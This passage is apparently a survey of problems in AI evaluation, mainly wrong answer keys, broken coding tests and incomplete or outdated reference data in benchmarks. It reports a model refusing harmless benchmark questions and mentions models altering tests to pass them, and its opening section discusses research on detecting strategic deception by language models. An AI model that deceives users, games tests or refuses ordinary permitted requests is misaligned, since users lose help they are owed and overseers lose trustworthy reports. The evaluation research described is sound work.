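Another reply is to study natural behaviours, as Karvonen and colleagues did. They point out that a planted behaviour often shows up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. In their cases, the cause was in the prompt and the difficulty was recognising its effect. This could explain why the same kinds of tools helped in auditing games but not in their study. The difference in tasks may also have contributed, since the investigator in an auditing game has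 to discover the behaviour, whereas in their study Claude was told the behaviour and had to judge its cause.

### Why deception is hard to label

Planting a behaviour is even less satisfactory when the label depends on what a model believes or intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider tools meant to detect *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. Testing such a tool requires clearly deceptive examples and clearly honest ones. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough of these, for three reasons.

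A model can mislead someone by reflex, without trying to make them believe anything. For example, if researchers train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, it may just be responding to the name. To find out, they would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts to what Alice already knows or suspects.

A model that says something false may also be role-playing. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. This answer would count as dishonest in the test, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

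A prompt can change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this under questioning and was hard to talk out of it. They think Gemini may have accepted the claim, in which case calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove these problems. Researchers can train a model on documents that present a false claim as true, but they still have to check whether the model believes the claim, and training it to hide the belief makes that harder. They could instead take labels from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since some models state there that they intend to deceive. But a detector could do well on those examples just by recognising words about deception, and miss a model that never writes its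 intention.

Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently show that deception detectors work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail. In the meantime, they see value in detecting specific things that models already do, such as altering a test to pass it. Researchers can label these cases from the model's actions, without deciding what it intended.

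## What happens when reference answers are wrong?

Audits keep finding wrong multiple-choice keys and faulty software tests in widely used benchmarks, even though checking a key, or whether a test accepts good code, is usually easier than determining whether a model meant to deceive someone.

### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students helped collect the questions from free websites. In *broken benchmark mmlu*, a forum thread, one commenter guessed that 1% or 2% of the set was mislabelled. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), 14 experts rechecked 3,000 questions, found a higher error rate, and released the results as MMLU-Redux. Some errors were clerical, such as an answer listed as C in MMLU but B in the source. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors, including one whose marked answer was to send the American army to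 West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applies a larger version of these annotations to 5,984 questions and counts 374 (6.25%) as faulty.

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used language models to find answer keys that might be wrong. They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found errors in another 29 and could not resolve the last six.

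All 63 answer keys that could be resolved were wrong. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a third option. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

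This rule has high precision but low recall. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the rule flagged only 34 of them (40%). Requiring all twelve models to agree lowers recall. If each model independently gave the right answer 93% of the time, all twelve would be right on only 42% of the questions (0.93¹²). If the rule also caught 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux had missed, the whole set would contain about 158 wrong keys (63 / 0.4). That is 2.9% of the questions, less than the 6.25% above, probably because MMLU-Redux also marks unclear questions.

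### Faulty tests for code

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. A model has to add a feature, and hidden tests check whether its code works. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

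In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, repeating the check several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these figures exclude any faults the filter missed.

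The reviewers found four main faults. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task is to let users export a table to a file.

- *Overly strict tests* require details of the code that the instructions never mention. The tests might work only if the new function is called "write_rows".
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, such as a particular date format in the exported file.
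- *Low-coverage tests* check too little. A test might confirm that a file appears but not that it contains the table.
- *Misleading prompts* point to the wrong behaviour. The instructions might ask for commas between the columns when the tests expect tabs.

Low-coverage tests let bad code pass, while the other three faults mostly make good code fail. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that failed all of them could not score above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. That model may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, guessed the unstated details, or remembered the original code from its training data.

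OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro after an earlier audit found design faults and contamination in SWE-bench Verified, but it has now withdrawn that recommendation. Both benchmarks use tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the model doesn't see. OpenAI would prefer tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### How much do corrections change the score?

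In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers who knew the relevant subfields audited six benchmarks. They found that most of the audited answers marked wrong involved a wrong reference solution, an unclear question or a grader's mistake. After they corrected solutions and repaired or excluded flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark.

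Part of such a rise can come from how an audit selects its cases. Reviewers who look mainly at failures miss undeserved passes, and correcting those would lower the score. Excluding questions that models often fail also raises scores, even if the references were right. In the medical audit described earlier, scores rose two or three points after 125 questions were removed. That rise is not evidence that the keys were wrong, because the audit looked for suspicious keys mostly where models disagreed or failed.

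### Do rankings survive?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose the order matters more than the scores. Wrong keys don't necessarily change the order. Let *e* be the share of keys that are wrong, *a* the share of questions a model answers correctly, and *k* the number of options. If a model that makes a mistake picks one of the wrong options at random, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − a) / (k − 1)

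The first term covers right answers to questions with sound keys, and the second covers mistakes that happen to match a wrong key. Subtracting one model's score from another's gives

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e × k / (k − 1))

With four options and 5% of the keys wrong, every gap shrinks to 93% of its true size, but the better model stays ahead.

This changes if one model has memorised the wrong keys. The table shows three models on 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys.

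| Model | Truly right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: right on 97% of all questions | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| B: right on 93% of all questions | 93.0% | 88.5% |
| C: right on 93% of the sound questions, and has memorised the 50 wrong keys | 88.4% | 93.4% |

Model C is the worst of the three but ranks first. It would still outscore model A if it had memorised only 39 of the 50 wrong reference answers.

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmark rankings are generally more reliable than the scores behind them. In 2024, he and Florian Dorner showed that someone comparing two classifiers on a fixed labelling budget should usually label many items once rather than fewer items several times. Extra items reduce chance variation, which often helps more than cleaner labels.

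Some of the audits support this view. Removing the 125 medical questions hardly changed the order of the models. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), dropping 140 flagged questions raised the average gap between two ways of getting an answer from a model only slightly, from 4.1 to 4.4 points. But the medical result was a weak test, because the models' accuracy on US licensing questions ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%, and a few per cent of wrong keys could hardly reverse differences of that size. The four leading models had overlapping confidence intervals on all four question sets, so their order was already uncertain.

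Other evidence, however, suggests that wrong labels can change how models rank. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. On the mislabelled images they corrected, smaller models often did better than larger ones, apparently because the larger models had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes from the training data. The order of two models could therefore depend on how many such images a test contained. The MMLU-Redux team also found that label errors were common enough to change the ranking of language models. In a more extreme example from Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after researchers revised one benchmark.

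These findings are compatible. Rankings remain reliable when wrong reference answers affect all models similarly and the true gaps between models are large. They become unreliable when a model has learned the same errors that the test contains, or when scores are so close that a few faulty questions decide the order. Leading models often score that close together on older benchmarks, so their rankings, which people care about most, are among the least reliable.

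### Finding wrong keys from patterns of answers

*Item response theory* is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. Sander Land and Daniel Bikel used it to look for wrong keys in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, with language models in place of people. They describe each question by a curve with four parameters:

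P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model's answer matches the key, θ is the model's ability, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The difficulty *b* sets where on the ability scale the curve changes, and *a* sets how steeply. The floor *c* is the probability of a match for a very weak model, which may be guessing. The ceiling *d* is the probability for an extremely able one.

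A sound question should have a ceiling near 1, but a question with a wrong key has a ceiling near 0 because able models rarely give the keyed answer. The table shows both curves with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Model's ability | Chance of matching the key, ceiling of 1 | Chance of matching the key, ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 26% | 25% |
| 0 (average) | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 (strong) | 99% | 0.4% |

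Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two don't. With a ceiling of 1, the probability of this result is 0.26 × 0.375 × 0.013, or about 0.1%. With a ceiling of 0, it is 0.25 × 0.875 × 0.996, or about 22%. A ceiling of 0 fits the result far better, so the key is suspect.

Land and Bikel make this comparison for every question. They first estimate the models' abilities from questions on which better models generally do better, then hold the abilities fixed. For each question, they find the best values of *a*, *b* and *c* with the ceiling set to 1, and again with it set to 0. The score is the difference in average log-likelihood per model:

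Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive score means that a ceiling of 0 fits better. Estimating the ceiling instead works less well, partly because most estimates are almost exactly 1, so they can't be used to rank those questions. The estimate can also be misleading. One mislabelled question got a ceiling of 0.73, although its Δℓ was clearly positive.

They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions with the highest scores, 95% had wrong reference answers. Much of this success comes from the best models' tendency to disagree with wrong reference answers. Ranking questions instead by how often the ten best models disagreed with the reference answer gave 91.5%.

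The 95% is based on GPT-5.4's labels of which references were wrong, given other models' arguments for and against each one, and it excludes questions with no clear best answer. But Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand. They also found that the method needs a large group of models. Precision among the top 100 questions was 98% with all 114 models but 71% with seven.

The method can't use a question that every model answers the same way, because such a question doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Yue and Vance looked for those questions, so the two approaches complement each other. Land and Bikel set aside 27 questions on which all their ordinary language models had disagreed with the reference, read them, and judged that most were mislabelled.

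### Inherited errors

Many wrong references come from an older dataset. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is how many apples Marin and his neighbour Nancy eat in 30 days if they each eat four a day. The answer is 240, but the stored answer is 150, as if Nancy ate only one apple a day. A later project turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test and kept 150 as the key. The wrong options were taken from models' mistakes, so 240 isn't among them.

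Another error spread from one dataset to the next. SciBench includes a calculus problem about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, and gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model, the key became 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, which tests whether LLM judges can pick the better of two replies, then used the MMLU-Pro key to pair a reply of 198.7, counted as correct, with one of 202.7. Both are wrong, so a judge that worked out the right answer would have no reason to prefer either.

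Rules that assign labels automatically also cause errors. RM-Bench, which tests models that score replies, pairs a very short "good" reply with a long, well-formatted "bad" one to see whether a model prefers style to substance. Some of the short replies are useless, including one that responds to a request for a program by restating the request, while the "bad" reply contains working code. Δℓ was positive for 32% of the questions analysed in the hardest chat set.

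These errors last because dataset makers treat a published label as settled. A correction to GSM8K doesn't reach the datasets derived from it unless each one records where its questions came from.

### Wrong keys as a test for contamination

Wrong reference answers can also help reveal contamination. A model may match a correct reference because it knew the answer, but if it matches many wrong ones, it probably learned them somewhere. Land and Bikel tested *reward models*, which score replies and help train other models, and found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the references they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It also scores highly on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks they audited.

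The resemblance to model C doesn't prove that the test was in the model's training data. Its makers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have chosen their data and final model partly by benchmark results, which would favour a model with the same quirks as the benchmarks. The makers haven't released the training data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

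A more common test is whether a model can reproduce a question. In *From Small to Large*, twelve models received only the answer options from medical questions and tried to write the questions. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of them and the weakest 9.3%. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and 14.5 points higher when they had to answer without options.

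A capable model can infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it, and easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Across models, reconstruction rates correlated with accuracy at 0.87, which would fit either explanation. The models could not reconstruct most of the questions they answered correctly, so familiarity probably didn't account for most of the score. Agreement with wrong answer keys is harder to explain as skill, but measuring it requires a reasonably long list of known errors.

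### Can models correct the keys that score them?

Using models to find wrong reference answers can fail when the models make the same mistake. They may all disagree with a correct reference answer, and replacing it would turn their mistake into the reference answer. If the reference answer already contains that mistake, the models will match it and the error will go unnoticed.

Models share many mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. The researchers estimated that chance would produce 26% to 27%. They therefore treated the 134 questions on which all three models disagreed with the answer key as candidates for review, not as confirmed errors.

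In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), the eight candidate answers to a medical question often agreed. On three benchmarks, 13.4% to 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong according to the answer keys, though some of those keys may be wrong themselves. On the much harder MedXpertQA, the candidates agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those shared answers contradicted the key, which amounts to about 23% of all questions. If each of these contradictions were flagged as a possible key error, only about one flag in five would be a real error, even if 5% of the keys were wrong and the candidates opposed every one of them.

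This explains why Yue and Vance's rule worked so well. MMLU is easy for current models, so when twelve of them agree, they are rarely all wrong. On questions near the limit of what models can do, the same rule would produce mostly false alarms.

Asking a model to argue for the other side may not help much. In the same medical study, telling models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving them documents with contrary evidence changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. In the audit that removed 125 medical questions, the second reviewer was told to defend the key but was given no new information about the question, so that reviewer's rejection of a key is weaker evidence than it seems.

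Human checks of model-reported errors have had mixed results. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* checked three suspicious questions by hand and found independent evidence that the answer key was wrong for only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to report 872 major errors in published papers. An astrophysicist looked at a few of the claims and quickly found mistakes in them. In one paper, a conclusion that Claude had listed as an error was somewhat generous but backed by evidence.

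Checking only flagged cases misses errors that models share with the reference, so people also have to examine cases that were not flagged. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) did this for four AI systems that searched companies' annual reports for financial limits in their loan agreements. When all four reported a limit, a reading of the full document confirmed it in 138 of 140 cases. When all four reported none, the full reading found one in 16 of 220 cases. All four missed these limits because they used the same rules about which passages to read and what to count as a limit. Other language models did the full readings and could also have shared mistakes, but they had the whole document.

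Given this objection, models should not rewrite answer keys on their own, but they can still be used to choose what people check. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro formed a view before seeing the automated analysis, so they were less likely to simply accept it. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks as well would have shown how many faults the filter missed.

### Easy questions need nearly perfect keys

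A benchmark in which 3% of the reference answers are wrong can still separate a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. But it is nearly useless for measuring *reliability*, or how consistently a model succeeds at tasks it should always get right. Suppose one model fails 1% of easy questions and another fails 0.1%. If both are marked wrong on every question with a wrong reference answer, their measured failure rates are 4.0% and 3.1%, which hides most of the tenfold difference between them.

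In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) made what they call *platinum benchmarks*. They removed or corrected faulty questions from fifteen existing benchmarks, so that any remaining failure would probably be the model's error. Leading models still made mistakes on simple tasks, including primary-school mathematics.

Google DeepMind has since built a benchmark of easy questions from scratch. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team wrote the questions in families, each with an original and several variants that need the same skill, and kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed at least once. As with SimpleQA, this filter favours faulty questions.

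The researchers began with 315 complete families. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped 64 families in which fewer than three of the four succeeded. This confirmed that the originals in the other 251 families were easy, but an audit still removed 115 of those families (46%) as unfit for measuring reliability. Their problems included ambiguity, wrong references, grading trouble and variants that had changed the task. The final set has 136 families of four questions.

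The main score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct replies in a row. Each model answers every question six times. If *c* of the six replies are right, the probability that four of them chosen at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 items from *n*. This is 1 for six right replies, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The software multiplies the results for the four questions. A model with one wrong reply among its 24 therefore scores only 1/3 on that family.

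GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of individual replies right and scored 92.4% on families, the best result. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of replies right but scored only 63.0% on families. Some of its failures were refusals to answer harmless questions, and counting those as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

One wrong reference gives a perfect model 0 on the whole family. If a share *e* of the references were wrong and the errors were spread at random, a perfect model would score about (1 − e)⁴. With 2% of references wrong, or about 11 of the 544 questions, it would score about 92.2%, similar to GPT-6.2 Astra. The same error rate would hardly matter on most benchmarks.

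Kelly and colleagues checked for wrong reference answers by having Claude Fable 5.2 examine failed replies from all 18 models. It flagged only 3% of the failed replies as possibly correct. It attributed 73% to misreading images, which the human testers read relatively well, so most of the failures are probably the models' own errors.

That average is less informative about the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, so its four attempts at a question almost always had the same result. Consistent failure could come from a wrong reference or from a weakness in the model. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although human reviewers had judged it clear and its reference correct. The four human testers had answered only the original questions, not the variants. Having people answer the few questions that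 GPT-6.2 Astra always fails, without seeing the references, would help show whether the model or the benchmark is at fault.

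## What happens when the reference data is incomplete?

Even if every reference answer is correct, a benchmark can fail good replies because something is missing from it. The gap can be in four places:

- *The list of answers.* A question has several right answers, and the dataset stores only some of them. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a researcher checked 100 items from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Three references were wrong, and another five left out acceptable answers.
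- *The judged documents.* A search system finds a useful document that nobody has labelled as relevant.
- *The question.* It omits a condition that the answer depends on, such as a year or a country.
- *The date.* The answer was right when someone wrote it but has since changed.

### Pooling

Search benchmarks are especially prone to gaps, because people can't read every document for every query. The TREC-8 collection from 1999 has 50 search topics and about 525,000 documents, which makes about 26 million pairs of topic and document to judge. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how the collection's makers used *pooling*. They combined the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of search results and had people judge only those. This took 86,830 judgments, about 0.3% of the possible pairs. Software that scores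 a system on the collection treats every unjudged document as irrelevant.

Pooling is fair to the systems that supplied the documents, because people have judged their top results. But a newer system may find relevant documents that the earlier ones all missed, and each of these counts against it.

Suppose ten documents are relevant to a query, but only six of them have labels. Two systems each return ten documents. System A finds five of the labelled documents and no other relevant ones. System B finds four of the labelled documents and three of the unlabelled relevant ones. People have judged the rest of both lists irrelevant.

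| How the unlabelled documents count | A's recall | B's recall | A's precision | B's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As irrelevant | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Left out of the score | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| As relevant (correct) | 5/10 = 0.50 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

Under the usual rule, A looks better, although B finds more relevant documents. Leaving out unjudged documents requires no extra judgements and puts B ahead on precision. But B would still get 0.57 if its three unjudged documents were irrelevant, and then its true precision would be 0.40 and A would be better. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that neither rule treats new and old systems equally.

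The size of the problem depends on the pool. Voorhees and colleagues had people judge 3,842 more TREC-8 documents, retrieved by five new searches (three using neural networks) and 52 old ones that the original pool had left out. Only 158 (4%) were relevant, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed. The original pool was deep and varied, and included searches that people had refined by hand. But the best neural system ranked only 51st out of 134 on this collection, so a much stronger system might find more relevant documents that the pool missed.

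### Filling the gaps by debate

Many newer search benchmarks have far fewer labels. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 3,657 queries from seven test sets, with about two labelled passages per query. They ran 25 search systems and judged the unlabelled results with a method called DREAM. On average, 17.1% of the top ten results were relevant but unlabelled. The share was higher for more advanced systems. It was 14.6% for BM25, an old keyword method, and 22.3% when a newer technique called MuGI rewrote the query for BM25.

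DREAM uses two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One starts from the position that a passage is relevant to a query, and the other from the position that it isn't. Both receive the query, its known answers and the passage. In each round, each copy criticises the other's argument, picks out evidence from the passage and gives a label, which may differ from its starting position. If the two copies give the same label, DREAM accepts it. If they still disagree after two rounds, three paid online workers read the arguments and vote.

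After a simple filter removed obviously irrelevant passages, DREAM judged 116,622 query-passage pairs. The workers had to settle only 3.5% of them, at a cost of about $506. The process added 29,824 relevant passages to the 6,976 already labeled.

Ban and colleagues tested the method on 700 pairs that experts had labelled. When the debaters agreed, they identified 98.4% of the relevant passages but also marked 8.1% of the irrelevant ones as relevant. A single copy of the model did far worse, marking half of the irrelevant passages as relevant. But most passages are irrelevant, so even an 8.1% error rate produces many wrong labels. If the same error rates hold throughout, correcting for sensitivity and specificity implies that roughly 7,000 of the 29,824 new labels are wrong, and that the average share of missing labels is nearer 13% than 17.1%. The workers can't catch these errors, because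 they see only the cases on which the debaters disagree. More rounds of debate did not reliably reduce mistaken agreement either.

Filling the gaps in the labels changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems, but newer systems didn't always gain the most. The share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten rose from 42% to 65% for BM25, and from 76% to 87% for Arctic, a recent neural system. Arctic had more unlabelled passages in its results, but it had already found a labelled one for most queries, and finding a second doesn't raise this measure.

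### Undeserved credit for refusing

Missing labels can also distort tests of abstention. In conversational retrieval, a search system finds documents for each turn of a conversation, and a second model, the *reader*, answers from them. The reader should abstain if the documents don't contain the answer. A common shortcut is to assume the answer is missing whenever none of the documents is labeled "relevant".

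*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a user asking why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search system found a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The dataset listed this document as irrelevant, although the document it listed as relevant contained the same passage. The shortcut would therefore penalize a reader model for answering correctly and reward it for refusing.

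Kochergin and Konovalov tested the shortcut on 858 conversation turns with four search systems, using the language model phi-4 to judge whether the top five documents contained the answer. When the weakest system returned no labelled document, the answer was missing 68% of the time, compared with 10% for the strongest system. A separate audit by Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't know which system had found the documents, gave 70% and 21%. The shortcut is least reliable for the best systems, in large part because they seldom fail, so missing labels account for more of their apparent failures.

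The judges might have accepted documents that were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer. To check, Kochergin and Konovalov had a reader model, Qwen3-4B, answer questions from the documents. When no document had a label, they called the case a *false miss* if phi-4 found the answer in the documents and a *true miss* if it didn't. The reader answered 62–67% of false misses correctly, compared with 23–30% of true misses. Without documents it got 1% right, mostly because it abstained, as instructed.

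This is good evidence that many false misses did contain the answer. The reader's success on some true misses suggests phi-4 was also too strict at times. But the test covered only the three weaker search systems, so it doesn't directly confirm the 10% figure for the strongest system.

The problem was smaller but still present on MTRAG, a benchmark whose labels came from people who checked the search results. The shortcut's precision there fell from 72% with a weak system to 50% with the strongest. On the first dataset, replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend using a judge to decide whether each set of retrieved documents contains the answer, and testing that judge on documents from unrelated conversations. Four smaller judges marked 7% to 31% of those documents as containing the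 answer.

### Questions with a missing condition

One question in the Natural Questions dataset asks who the richest club in the championship is, without specifying the championship, the year or what counts as rich. The reference answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to look for such underspecified questions in four datasets. It flagged 16% to 53% of the questions, depending on the dataset. These rates are rough because the model classified only 71% to 77% of questions correctly in their tests.

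They then gave a model the reference and had it rewrite each flagged question to be specific. On the flagged items from Natural Questions, GPT-4o's word-overlap F1 rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. That is an upper limit, since a rewritten question may hint at the answer.

Rewriting a question can also hide a wrong reference answer. Another flagged question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". The reference answer is Mendelssohn, but "Here Comes the Bride" is by Wagner, as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered. If someone rewrote the question to fit Mendelssohn, models would score better and nobody would notice the mistake.

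A dataset can instead store an answer for each reading of a question. For example, AmbigQA lists two answers to the question of who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is: Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, of which 58.5% were ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% when only the answer to one randomly chosen reading counted as correct, and 75.6% when an answer to any reading did. The higher score is the fairer measure of what the model knows, while the lower one is closer to how often a user with one reading in mind would get the answer they wanted.

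When a question is underspecified, the best reply is often to ask what the user means. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models answered complete and underspecified versions of the same questions. When details were missing, the share of correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%, but wrong answers also fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. A grader that marks those replies wrong would make the models look much less careful than they were.

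Dataset makers sometimes accidentally leave out information that a question depends on. *FinExam-10K* (2026) checked 90 of its finance exam questions and found that 23 lacked a text, table or figure needed to answer them. Many of the 23 came from long cases whose questions had been split into separate items. Only one of the 23 was among the 30 items from the easiest group. Some "hard" questions were therefore hard only because information was missing, much like the coding tasks whose tests enforced unstated requirements.

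### Answers that go out of date

SelfAware, a dataset from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks with answers from a web search in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the reference answers differed. On 17% to 24% of these questions, GPT-4o mini gave the up-to-date answer and the benchmark marked it wrong.

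Not every difference is due to age, because the search made mistakes in about one case in ten and some references may have been wrong from the start. The 64% comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and looks too high for age alone to explain. Still, outdated references are a serious problem for anyone measuring current knowledge. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes present old information as current, and scoring against an outdated reference would mark those answers correct. A judge that can override the reference can't be relied on to correct this, because its own knowledge also goes out of date.

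One solution is to put a date in the question, as the guidelines for *ListQA* (2026) require. The answer then stays correct, but the question no longer tests whether a model is up to date. To test that, dataset makers can store the date of each answer and an expiry date, after which someone must recheck the answer. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels questions with the expected time until the answer changes, which could help set expiry dates. Some answers will change before they expire, for instance when a prime minister resigns unexpectedly.

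Rechecking answers takes continuing work. *OKBench* (2025) notes that FreshQA, a set of about 600 questions with changing answers, relies on people to update it regularly. *LiveSearch* (2026) automates this for financial questions by storing a program that looks up each answer, which works only for facts in a database. The software runs the programs every day and saves a dated copy of the answers, and each evaluation records which copy it used. Two models' scores are comparable only if they are based on the same questions and on answers saved on the same date.

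### Choosing a remedy

Storing several references works well when a question has few valid answers. *CulturalCrosswords* (2026) accepts listed alternatives to the reference but warns that its list is incomplete. *CMASS* (2026) is stricter about questions whose answer is a list. It requires either a document that gives the full list or its length, or a check of every member of a fixed group, such as all the countries in the European Union. Without either, it requires a recorded search that found no further answers and left no plausible candidate unresolved.

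When there are too many possible answers to list, people can review just the replies that differ from the reference. Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026), in *TalkTag*, did this for a tool that marks grammatical errors in transcripts of children's speech, such as the missing past-tense ending in "Yesterday I walk to school". The tool's output differed from the reference on 44 of 687 test utterances. They reviewed these *blind*, without knowing which version came from the tool, and found both versions acceptable in 20 cases and preferred the tool's in 5. After this review, the tool's score on the 87 utterances with at least one marked error rose from 66.7% to 82.8%. Reviewers who know the source might favour the official reference or a tool they built themselves.

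| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several references per item | A search for further answers to each question | The list may still be incomplete |
| Leaving out unjudged results | None | Assumes that unjudged results are as good as judged ones |
| Labels from a model | Computing, and people for the hard cases | Nobody notices when the model is confidently wrong |
| Dated answers with an expiry | Regular rechecking for as long as the test is in use | Some answers change before they expire |
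| Blind review of disagreements | Expert time, though only for a small share of replies | Misses errors that the tool and the reference share |

### Does adding models' answers favour those models?

If dataset makers add only the valid answers that a tested model gave, that model gains an advantage, because a model tested later may give a different valid answer that isn't on the list. Voorhees and colleagues warn of the same risk when people judge extra documents from only a few search systems. The TalkTag review also has this limitation, so its 82.8% isn't comparable with another tool's score unless someone reviews that tool's disagreements in the same way.

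The solution is to judge every system's unlisted answers by the same rule, and to repeat this for each new system. In the earlier example, judging system B's three unlabelled documents would bring the number of known relevant documents to nine. A's recall would be 5/9, or 0.56, and B's 7/9, or 0.78. Both are slightly too high because nobody has found the tenth relevant document, but B is now correctly ahead. If a new system C finds the tenth, someone judges that document and the software recalculates all three scores.

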